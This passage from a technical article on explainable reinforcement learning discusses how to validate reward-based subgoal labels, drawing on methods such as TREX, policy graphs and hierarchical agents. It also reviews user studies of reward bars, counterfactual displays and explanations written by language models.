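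Retraining the warehouse robot without one reward component can give a misleading answer. If a collision ends the episode, a new robot trained without the collision penalty still takes the detour around people, because a collision would end its running bonus. This doesn't show that the penalty was irrelevant to the first robot. If the developer instead removes a potential-based approach term, the best policy stays the same, but the new robot may never learn to deliver. That failure would show that the term helped the robot learn, but not that "approach" was ever the subgoal.

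Retraining without a reward term is more informative with a control group of several agents trained on the full reward. Their behaviour will vary between training runs, and only a difference larger than that variation should count as an effect of the deleted term.

#### TREX: remove behaviour instead of reward

In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) retrain agents after removing pieces of behaviour. Their method explains agents that balance several objectives using weights set by the user. For each set of weights, they recorded 25 episodes of up to 500 steps and cut them into overlapping segments of 20 steps. They used the agent's network to encode each segment as a list of numbers, then grouped similar segments with a standard clustering algorithm.

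Rajapakse and colleagues next trained one imitator on all the segments and, for each group, another on all the segments except that group's. If leaving out a group lowers the return from one objective and raises the return from the other, the group probably helps set the balance between them. They give most weight to such opposite changes, because a fall in both returns could mean only that the imitator had poor training data.

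The clearest results come from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with one objective for speed and one for saving energy. With equal weights on the two objectives, the imitators earned the following returns.

| Training data | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without group 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without group 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without group 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

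Video of group 0 showed short, slow hops. Leaving them out raised the speed return by 34 per cent and lowered the energy return by 15 per cent, so the hops seem to be for saving energy. The paper's discussion says the opposite, but its returns and its description of the video both support this reading. Group 2 contained long, fast strides, and leaving it out lowered the speed return and raised the energy return.

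Group 1 fits less well because the imitator ran faster without it, even though it also showed longer and faster strides than group 0. The effect of removing a group depends on what remains in the training data, so it doesn't reveal the purpose of a segment taken by itself.

The results also varied with the weights and the robot. With three quarters of the weight on speed, leaving out any one of HalfCheetah's six groups changed each return by at most 5 per cent. Ant, a four-legged robot, has separate objectives for moving along two axes, and one group of fast diagonal movements served both. Without that group, the two returns fell by 14 and 13 per cent.

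Another difficulty is that the imitators only approximate the original agent. For HalfCheetah with equal weights, the imitator trained on everything had a speed return about 10 per cent below the original's, which is small compared with the effects in the table. For a swimming robot with a quarter of the weight on speed, the imitator's speed return was 36 per cent above the original's. Leaving out a group changed that return by at most 28 per cent, which is less than the difference between the imitator and the original.

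Segments of 20 steps are about the right length for subgoals, so developers could possibly use TREX to check subgoal labels. They could find the dominant reward term for each group of segments and test whether leaving the group out lowers the return from that term. Rajapakse and colleagues did not make this comparison.

### Use agents with known subgoals

The strongest test uses an agent whose subgoals its builders know. The simplest such agent is a scripted robot that switches between programs for travelling, avoiding people and fetching an access card. The script logs which program is running in every state, so each subgoal label can be checked against the log. A labelling method that passes this test could still fail on a neural network, but failing the test would be a serious warning.

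Accuracy should be measured separately for each subgoal and then averaged. If the robot spends 80 per cent of its time travelling, 15 per cent avoiding people and 5 per cent fetching the card, a method that always outputs "travelling" is right 80 per cent of the time, but its average accuracy over the three subgoals is only 33 per cent. No reward term covers fetching the card, so the method should report no clear subgoal while the robot is doing that.

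Hierarchical agents offer a learned alternative. An upper policy picks a goal and a lower policy tries to reach it, so the current goal can be read directly from the upper policy's output. Bonaert and colleagues (2020) proposed using these goals to explain an agent's behaviour. Rietz and colleagues combined such goals with reward decomposition. In their second agent, the upper policy chooses a point on an 11-by-11 grid and the lower policy drives there in steps of 0.25 m. The lower policy has separate values for navigation and for avoiding the obstacle.

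Knowing the goal made the values easier to interpret. In two states that differed only in the goal, driving east led to the same position, but the obstacle value for that action was ten times larger when the obstacle lay between the agent and its goal. The researchers compared such cases by eye. They didn't measure whether the values could identify the goal, and they left a user study for later.

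No published study appears to have compared dominant-term labels with known subgoals, so the method's accuracy is unknown, even for simple agents. A first test could use the trained agent included in the public code for Rietz and colleagues' paper, because an experimenter can give its lower policy a goal and then check whether the label matches that goal.

To see what such a test might reveal, suppose one target is 4 m to the agent's left, the other is 4 m to its right, and the obstacle is out of the way. The experimenter sends the agent to the right-hand target, and it covers 2.5 m in 10 steps. At every step, the reward for the version without a hierarchy subtracts the distance to each unvisited target, so the score can use the left and right distances as separate terms. The undiscounted totals, leaving out the constant penalty per step, are as follows.

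| Term | Drive right | Stand still | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the left target | −53.75 | −40 | −13.75 |
| Distance to the right target | −26.25 | −40 | +13.75 |
| Obstacle | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

The obstacle has the largest signed total, but it is irrelevant to the journey. The left-hand target has the largest absolute total, but the agent is driving away from it. Only the comparison with standing still identifies the right-hand target. This calculation tests only the selection rule, not the whole method, because the lower policy's reward depends only on the distance to the goal it is given.

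Before using the logged goals to judge subgoal labels, the experimenter should also check that the lower policy follows the goals it is given. If swapping the goal doesn't change the agent's movements, the logged goal can't show whether a label is right. Even when the policy does follow its goals, some of them, such as a point halfway to a target, may not match any reward term. The experimenter therefore has to decide in advance which term, if any, counts as correct for each goal.

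### Infer the purpose without the reward

When an agent has no explicit goals, a second method that doesn't use the reward can check the subgoal label. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) uses only a record of what the agent did and what happened next. It converts each situation into a short description, such as "holding an onion, pot empty", and counts how often each action and each new situation follows. The result is a policy graph, a network of situations joined by the probabilities of moving between them.

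A person then lists events that the agent might want to bring about, which the researchers call desires. A desire $d$ consists of a set of situations and an action to take in them. The agent's intention $I_d(s)$ is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire from situation $s$. Wherever the agent can't yet fulfil the desire, this is the average of the intentions in the situations that may follow:

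$$I_d(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, I_d(s')$$

For example, suppose the warehouse robot at the locked door turns back for the access card 80 per cent of the time, and picks it up 90 per cent of the times it gets there. If it never returns after missing either chance, its intention to fetch the card is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The developer compares this value with a commitment threshold, and would say that the robot intends to fetch the card if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.8.

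To compare thresholds, the developer can measure the share of time in which the agent has at least one intention above the threshold, and the probability that the agent fulfils an intention once the developer has attributed it. With a lower threshold, the developer can explain more of the behaviour but is wrong more often.

#### What the graphs found in a kitchen

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a game where two agents put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. Only delivery earns points, so a label based on reward could never be "cooking". The desires they listed were starting a pot, adding to a pot and serving the soup. They built each graph from 1,500 episodes.

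In one layout, with a threshold of 0.5, an agent had an attributed intention 77 per cent of the time and fulfilled it with 91 per cent probability. In a more cramped kitchen, the agents that specialised in serving had an attributed intention only about 15 per cent of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the game. Adding desires such as picking up a dish could explain more of that time.

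The gaps were sometimes more useful than the labels. One agent showed no intention between steps 200 and 280 of a game. Both pots held soup, but its partner kept passing onions over the counter instead of the plate the agent needed. Later in the same game, the agent reached a situation that was missing from the graph. It held soup and seemed about to serve it, but kept fiddling with an onion on the counter.

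*Policy Graphs and Intention* (2025), a later version of the work, describes a weak intention with a clear cause. An agent stood with a dish in front of a finished pot, but its intention to serve was only 0.505. Its partner was near the plates and often took one too, then got stuck with it and stopped cooking. The first agent therefore often left the soup to its partner.

The quality of a graph depends on the descriptions it uses. To test the descriptions, the researchers used the graph to choose actions and compared its score with the original agent's. For one agent in the cramped kitchen, the scores differed by 61 points with the simplest descriptions but by only 7 with the richest. Complex games such as chess may need too many descriptions for the method to work, and the method can't explain actions missing from the record.

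The intention measure is a forecast of how likely an agent is to fulfil a listed desire, whether or not it is aiming to. A robot that sets off a motion-sensitive light on 95 per cent of its trips would have an intention of 0.95 to turn on the light if somebody listed that as a desire. In the kitchen tests, an agent that chose its actions at random appeared to fulfil its intentions reliably in a few situations, because random movements there tended to bring about the desired event. These situations made up less than 0.1 per cent of its time.

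Agreement between a policy graph and a subgoal label is modest evidence that the label is right, because both are forecasts. Disagreement is more useful. For example, if the label is "delivery" but the graph shows that the robot will almost certainly fetch a card first, the reward terms probably omit that step.

#### Rewards that switch over time

Inverse reinforcement learning can provide another cross-check if it allows the reward to change during an episode. The model assumes that the agent is in one of several hidden modes at each step, each with its own reward function. If $z_t$ is the mode at step $t$, a common assumption is that the agent usually chooses actions that are good for that mode:

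$$p(a_t \mid s_t, z_t) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, Q_{z_t}(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

Here $Q_{z_t}$ is the value of an action under the mode's reward, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the agent picks the action with the highest value. Fitting the model to recorded behaviour gives estimates of each mode's reward, the chance of switching between modes, and the probability of each mode at every step.

The modes have no names, so their timing is the easiest thing to compare with the subgoal labels. If the label changes from "avoiding the person" to "approach" when the robot is past the person, a mode switch at about the same step supports that change. The inferred rewards are harder to compare with the labels because different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

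A switch in the model also may not correspond to anything inside the agent. The warehouse robot sidesteps and then drives on using a single policy, trained on one reward throughout. A model with two modes might describe that behaviour well, with one reward for moving sideways and another for moving forward. To find out whether the sidestep is a separate subgoal for the robot, a developer would still have to change the scene or look inside the network.

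## Show the label to people

A label that passes every test in the simulator can still mislead its reader, because every way of putting the totals into words or pictures leaves something out. The table shows the warehouse robot's sidestep in five formats, using the 10-step comparison with driving straight on.

| Format | What the reader sees | What the reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| One phrase | "Avoiding the person" | The alternative, the other terms and the size of the lead |
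| Ranked list | Collision first, approach second | Whether the lead is 48 points or half a point |
| A bar for each term | Collision +50, approach +2, energy −1.2 | When each difference arises |
| Chart over time | A 50-point gain at step 4, with approach behind until then and ahead afterwards | The totals, unless the reader adds them up |
| Text from a language model | A sentence or two in everyday words | Which parts come from the totals and which the model added |

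Bars show the gaps between reward terms, but one large term can make the others hard to see. If the collision bar is 10 cm tall, the approach bar is only 4 mm. Those heights are accurate, so it's better to print the numbers beside the bars than to rescale them.

### A bare label and a fuller statement

Suppose the person sometimes steps away before the robot arrives. A developer runs 20 pairs of simulations. Driving straight on hits the person in 18 of them, and in the other 2 the robot sidesteps when it didn't need to. The bare label is "Avoiding the person". A fuller statement would be:

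> Compared with driving straight on, the robot is avoiding the person. In 20 simulated runs of the next 10 steps, the robot hit nobody, while driving straight on hit the person in 18. Avoiding collisions gains 45 points on average, 43.6 more than the next largest reward term, with a standard error of about 3. The robot's own collision risk could still be as high as 14 per cent. These figures are a simulator's forecasts of reward and do not show what the robot's network represents.

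Someone who reads only the label could conclude that the robot is certain not to hit the person, which 20 clean runs can't prove. They could also think the robot has paused its delivery, although the same movement is labeled "approach" when compared with standing still. The most serious mistake would be to treat the label as a general rule and expect the robot to avoid everyone, including a visitor without a safety vest. The only warning against that is in the last sentence of the fuller statement, which a hurried reader may skip.

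Bystanders won't read five sentences on a passing robot. "Going around a person" is a safer phrase for them because it describes only the robot's movement, not its aims. The fuller statement suits a developer or an accident investigator.

### What people learn from reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed a simple strategy game to 124 people with no background in AI. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did. As an explanation, one group also saw bars for six types of expected future reward, such as damage to enemy forts. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates. A third saw both, and the control group saw neither.

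Afterwards, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. The group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). People who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also outscored those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps did not reach significance (p = 0.086).

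Only eight participants noticed that the agent expected a penalty for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, and all eight had seen reward bars. The fault came from training, when the agent sometimes attacked friendly units at random. A label naming only the largest reward component could easily have hidden it.

The bars helped less with predicting the agent's next move. Accuracy varied widely between decision points, and no group improved over time. At three points, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Participants with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At four other points, at least 75 per cent of the control group predicted correctly without an explanation. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand, which for a subgoal label would mean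 showing the phrase first and the bars on request.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people which reward term in each pair an agent valued more, or whether it had no preference. After screening, 127 people took part in a study with a motorway driving game and 159 in one with Pacman.

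Two of the four groups saw reward bars with still images, and the other two saw short videos without bars. The researchers also varied how they chose the moments to show. They either sampled them at random from the agent's runs or used HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that looks for moments when the choice of action matters most. In the driving game, it measured the importance of a state $s$ by the gap between the values of the best and worst actions:

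$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Reward bars improved accuracy in both games, while HIGHLIGHTS alone helped only in Pacman. People still struggled when two priorities were close, as with a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. They ranked its preferences correctly 55 per cent of the time with bars and HIGHLIGHTS, 44 per cent with bars at random moments, 26 per cent with HIGHLIGHTS videos and 18 per cent with random videos.

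Greater accuracy didn't make people more confident or satisfied. In the driving game, ratings didn't differ between groups. In Pacman, the group that saw random videos gave lower ratings than the others, but people who saw bars were no more satisfied than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos.

Two details of the design weaken the case for bars. In Pacman, the researchers derived the correct answers partly from the same learned values that the bars displayed, so a high score may show little more than that participants could read the chart. The agents also used the hybrid reward architecture, whose component values can describe futures that no single policy would produce, so a participant could read the bars correctly and still misjudge what the agent would do.

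### Show what the alternative leads to

Reward bars show amounts but not what would happen after an action. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) display two futures side by side in the driving game. One follows the agent's chosen action. The other starts with its second-best action and then follows the agent's policy, for 7 steps in the user studies. A red rectangle marks where the car would have been.

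In two studies, people identified agents' preferences more accurately with this display and reward bars together than with either alone. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) reports the same pattern for an earlier version of the method, in studies of 90 and 50 people. Confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the displays.

These results support showing the alternative next to a subgoal label, although participants judged the agents' general priorities rather than what an agent was doing at one moment. The alternative also has to last long enough to look different. If the warehouse robot were forced forward for only one step, its two pictures would look almost the same.

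### Identify an unknown agent's goal

Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, tested whether people could work out an agent's overall goal from an explanation. He trained four Ms. Pacman agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing a life. Each of 100 participants answered 16 questions by choosing among these goals, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. They also rated each type of explanation from 1 to 5.

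| Explanation | Correct goal | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar past situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Chart and one-sentence summary of the next 40 expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Participants who saw the reward chart did better than guessing mainly because of one agent. They identified its goal, losing a life, in 51 of 100 answers, probably because it was the only agent with negative rewards. For each of the other goals, they were right in only 27 to 31 of 100 answers. They noticed whether rewards were positive or negative, but most couldn't connect the size and timing of the rewards with a goal.

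A subgoal label gives people the name that these participants lacked, but this test can't measure how much the name helps. Telling people "eat dots" and then asking them for the goal reveals the answer, as Gyevnar and Towers also point out. A fair test has to ask for something the label doesn't state.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* reports that people's ratings of explanations were a poor guide to how well they could identify the agent's goal. Participants thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, yet it barely helped them find the goal. When they were very confident in an answer based on that description, they were right only 21 per cent of the time. They rated the reward chart lowest, although it produced the second-highest accuracy. Across all the explanations, confidence was only weakly related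 to accuracy. A short subgoal label can likewise feel clear without telling people much.

*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports a similar mismatch for altered game images that show what would have changed an agent's action. The images helped people understand agents' strategies but did not satisfy them. The better understanding also did not help them choose the right agent for a particular task.

### Let a language model write the explanation

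Towers used GPT-4o, a language model, to summarise the expected rewards in one sentence. Without information about the game, it could describe only the size and timing of rewards. With a description of the reward function, it could write that the agent was likely to shoot an alien or break a brick.

The summaries were easier to read but not always accurate. In one Breakout example, the expected reward peaked at 0.27, which in that game meant a 27 per cent chance of breaking a brick at that step. GPT-4o wrote that the agent was likely to break a brick, with a high level of confidence, even though its instructions explained how to read the numbers as probabilities. A fixed template that printed "27 per cent" would have avoided the mistake.

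*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such text identifies the wrong goal. The method trains a decision tree, a readable set of yes-or-no rules, to imitate the agent. It then gives a language model the rules that led to the current action and asks for an explanation.

The method was tested on a simulated medic and engineer in a search-and-rescue task. The agents follow either a rescue strategy, clearing rubble and helping victims as they find them, or a search strategy, exploring every room first. A human expert graded 20 of GPT-4's explanations for each row of the table, checking both the strategy and the specific goal, such as the room an agent was heading for.

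| Strategy and situation | Wrong strategy | Wrong specific goal |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue, goal more than one step away | 30% | 25% |
| Rescue, goal one step away | 0% | 0% |
| Rescue, move that fits both strategies | 10% | 15% |
| Search, goal more than one step away | 10% | 75% |
| Search, goal one step away | 0% | 30% |
| Search, move that fits both strategies | 10% | 65% |

Across all 120 explanations, GPT-4 got the strategy wrong 10 per cent of the time and the specific goal wrong 35 per cent. Errors were most common when a searching agent was still on its way somewhere, which is when a subgoal label would be most useful.

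When GPT-4 received a record of states and actions instead of the tree's rules, it got the goal wrong in all 20 ambiguous search cases. It tended to assume the agents were trying to rescue people, as one would expect from the task. Kim and colleagues' TalkToAgent carries a similar risk. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and would probably make fewer mistakes, but they still can't reliably name a goal if the input doesn't distinguish it from others.

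Zhang and colleagues also asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times as high with text based on the decision tree as with text based on the record of states and actions. Yet participants showed no significant preference between the two kinds of text, and they couldn't reliably spot invented facts. Some said in interviews that they liked an explanation even though they knew it didn't match the agent's strategy.

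The safest way to use a language model for a subgoal label is to have it reword a finished statement. Code should choose the reward term and fill in the numbers, and a second check should confirm that the reworded statement has the same term, alternative and horizon.

### Why a stated purpose is persuasive

A subgoal label explains behaviour by its purpose, and people tend to value such explanations. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 54 people each watched animations of seven out of 14 driving scenes and explained what a car did. Different prompts asked them for a description, the car's reasons for its actions, what had influenced it, or a change to the scene that would have altered its actions. Another 382 people rated the explanations other than the plain descriptions.

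Answers about reasons and influences both received slightly higher quality ratings than answers about changes to the scene. The prompts had little effect on trust. How much an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions best predicted its quality rating and whether raters felt it helped them judge when to trust the car. Telling the people who wrote the explanations that the car drove itself made no significant difference to the quality ratings.

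The low ratings were for explanations that change the scene, so they aren't evidence against giving an alternative action with a subgoal label. "If nobody had been there, the robot would have gone straight on" changes the scene, while "If the robot had gone straight on, it would have hit the person" changes the robot's action and so gives a reason for what it actually did. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues make the same distinction, but their prompt asked only for changes to the scene. They also caution that people may prefer other kinds of explanation in less familiar settings, such as warehouse management.

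The raters judged how satisfying an explanation was, not whether it was faithful. They watched animated cars and had no policy to check the explanations against. CEMA's user study has the same limitation. A false purpose could therefore be rated as highly as a true one if it sounded as sensible. For example, many people would accept "It is trying to get closer to the drop-off point" as the reason for the warehouse robot's sidestep.

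Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this after an accident by describing what the car "wanted", drawing attention away from its designers. Purposeful language can also lead people to see the machine as more human than it is, even if nobody intends to mislead them. Wording the label as a forecast of reward reduces both risks, but people may like that wording less.

### Test the label on people

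None of these studies showed people a single reward term by itself. Reward bars and paired outcomes give people more information than a bare label, so those results don't show that a label alone would help. The studies of short written explanations are more relevant because they suggest that people can feel confident in an uninformative statement and can accept a wrong one.

Researchers could run a direct test by showing four groups of people the same recordings of the warehouse robot. One group would see no label, one the correct label, one a plausible but wrong label, and one the fuller statement. Everyone would then predict what the robot would do after a change, such as the person stepping away or a crate replacing the person, and rate their confidence.

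If the correct label helps, the group that sees it should predict better than the group with no label. The group with the wrong label matters just as much, because if those people predict worse but are equally confident, the label can mislead readers without their noticing. The fuller statement is worth its length only if it improves predictions or makes people less confident when they are wrong.
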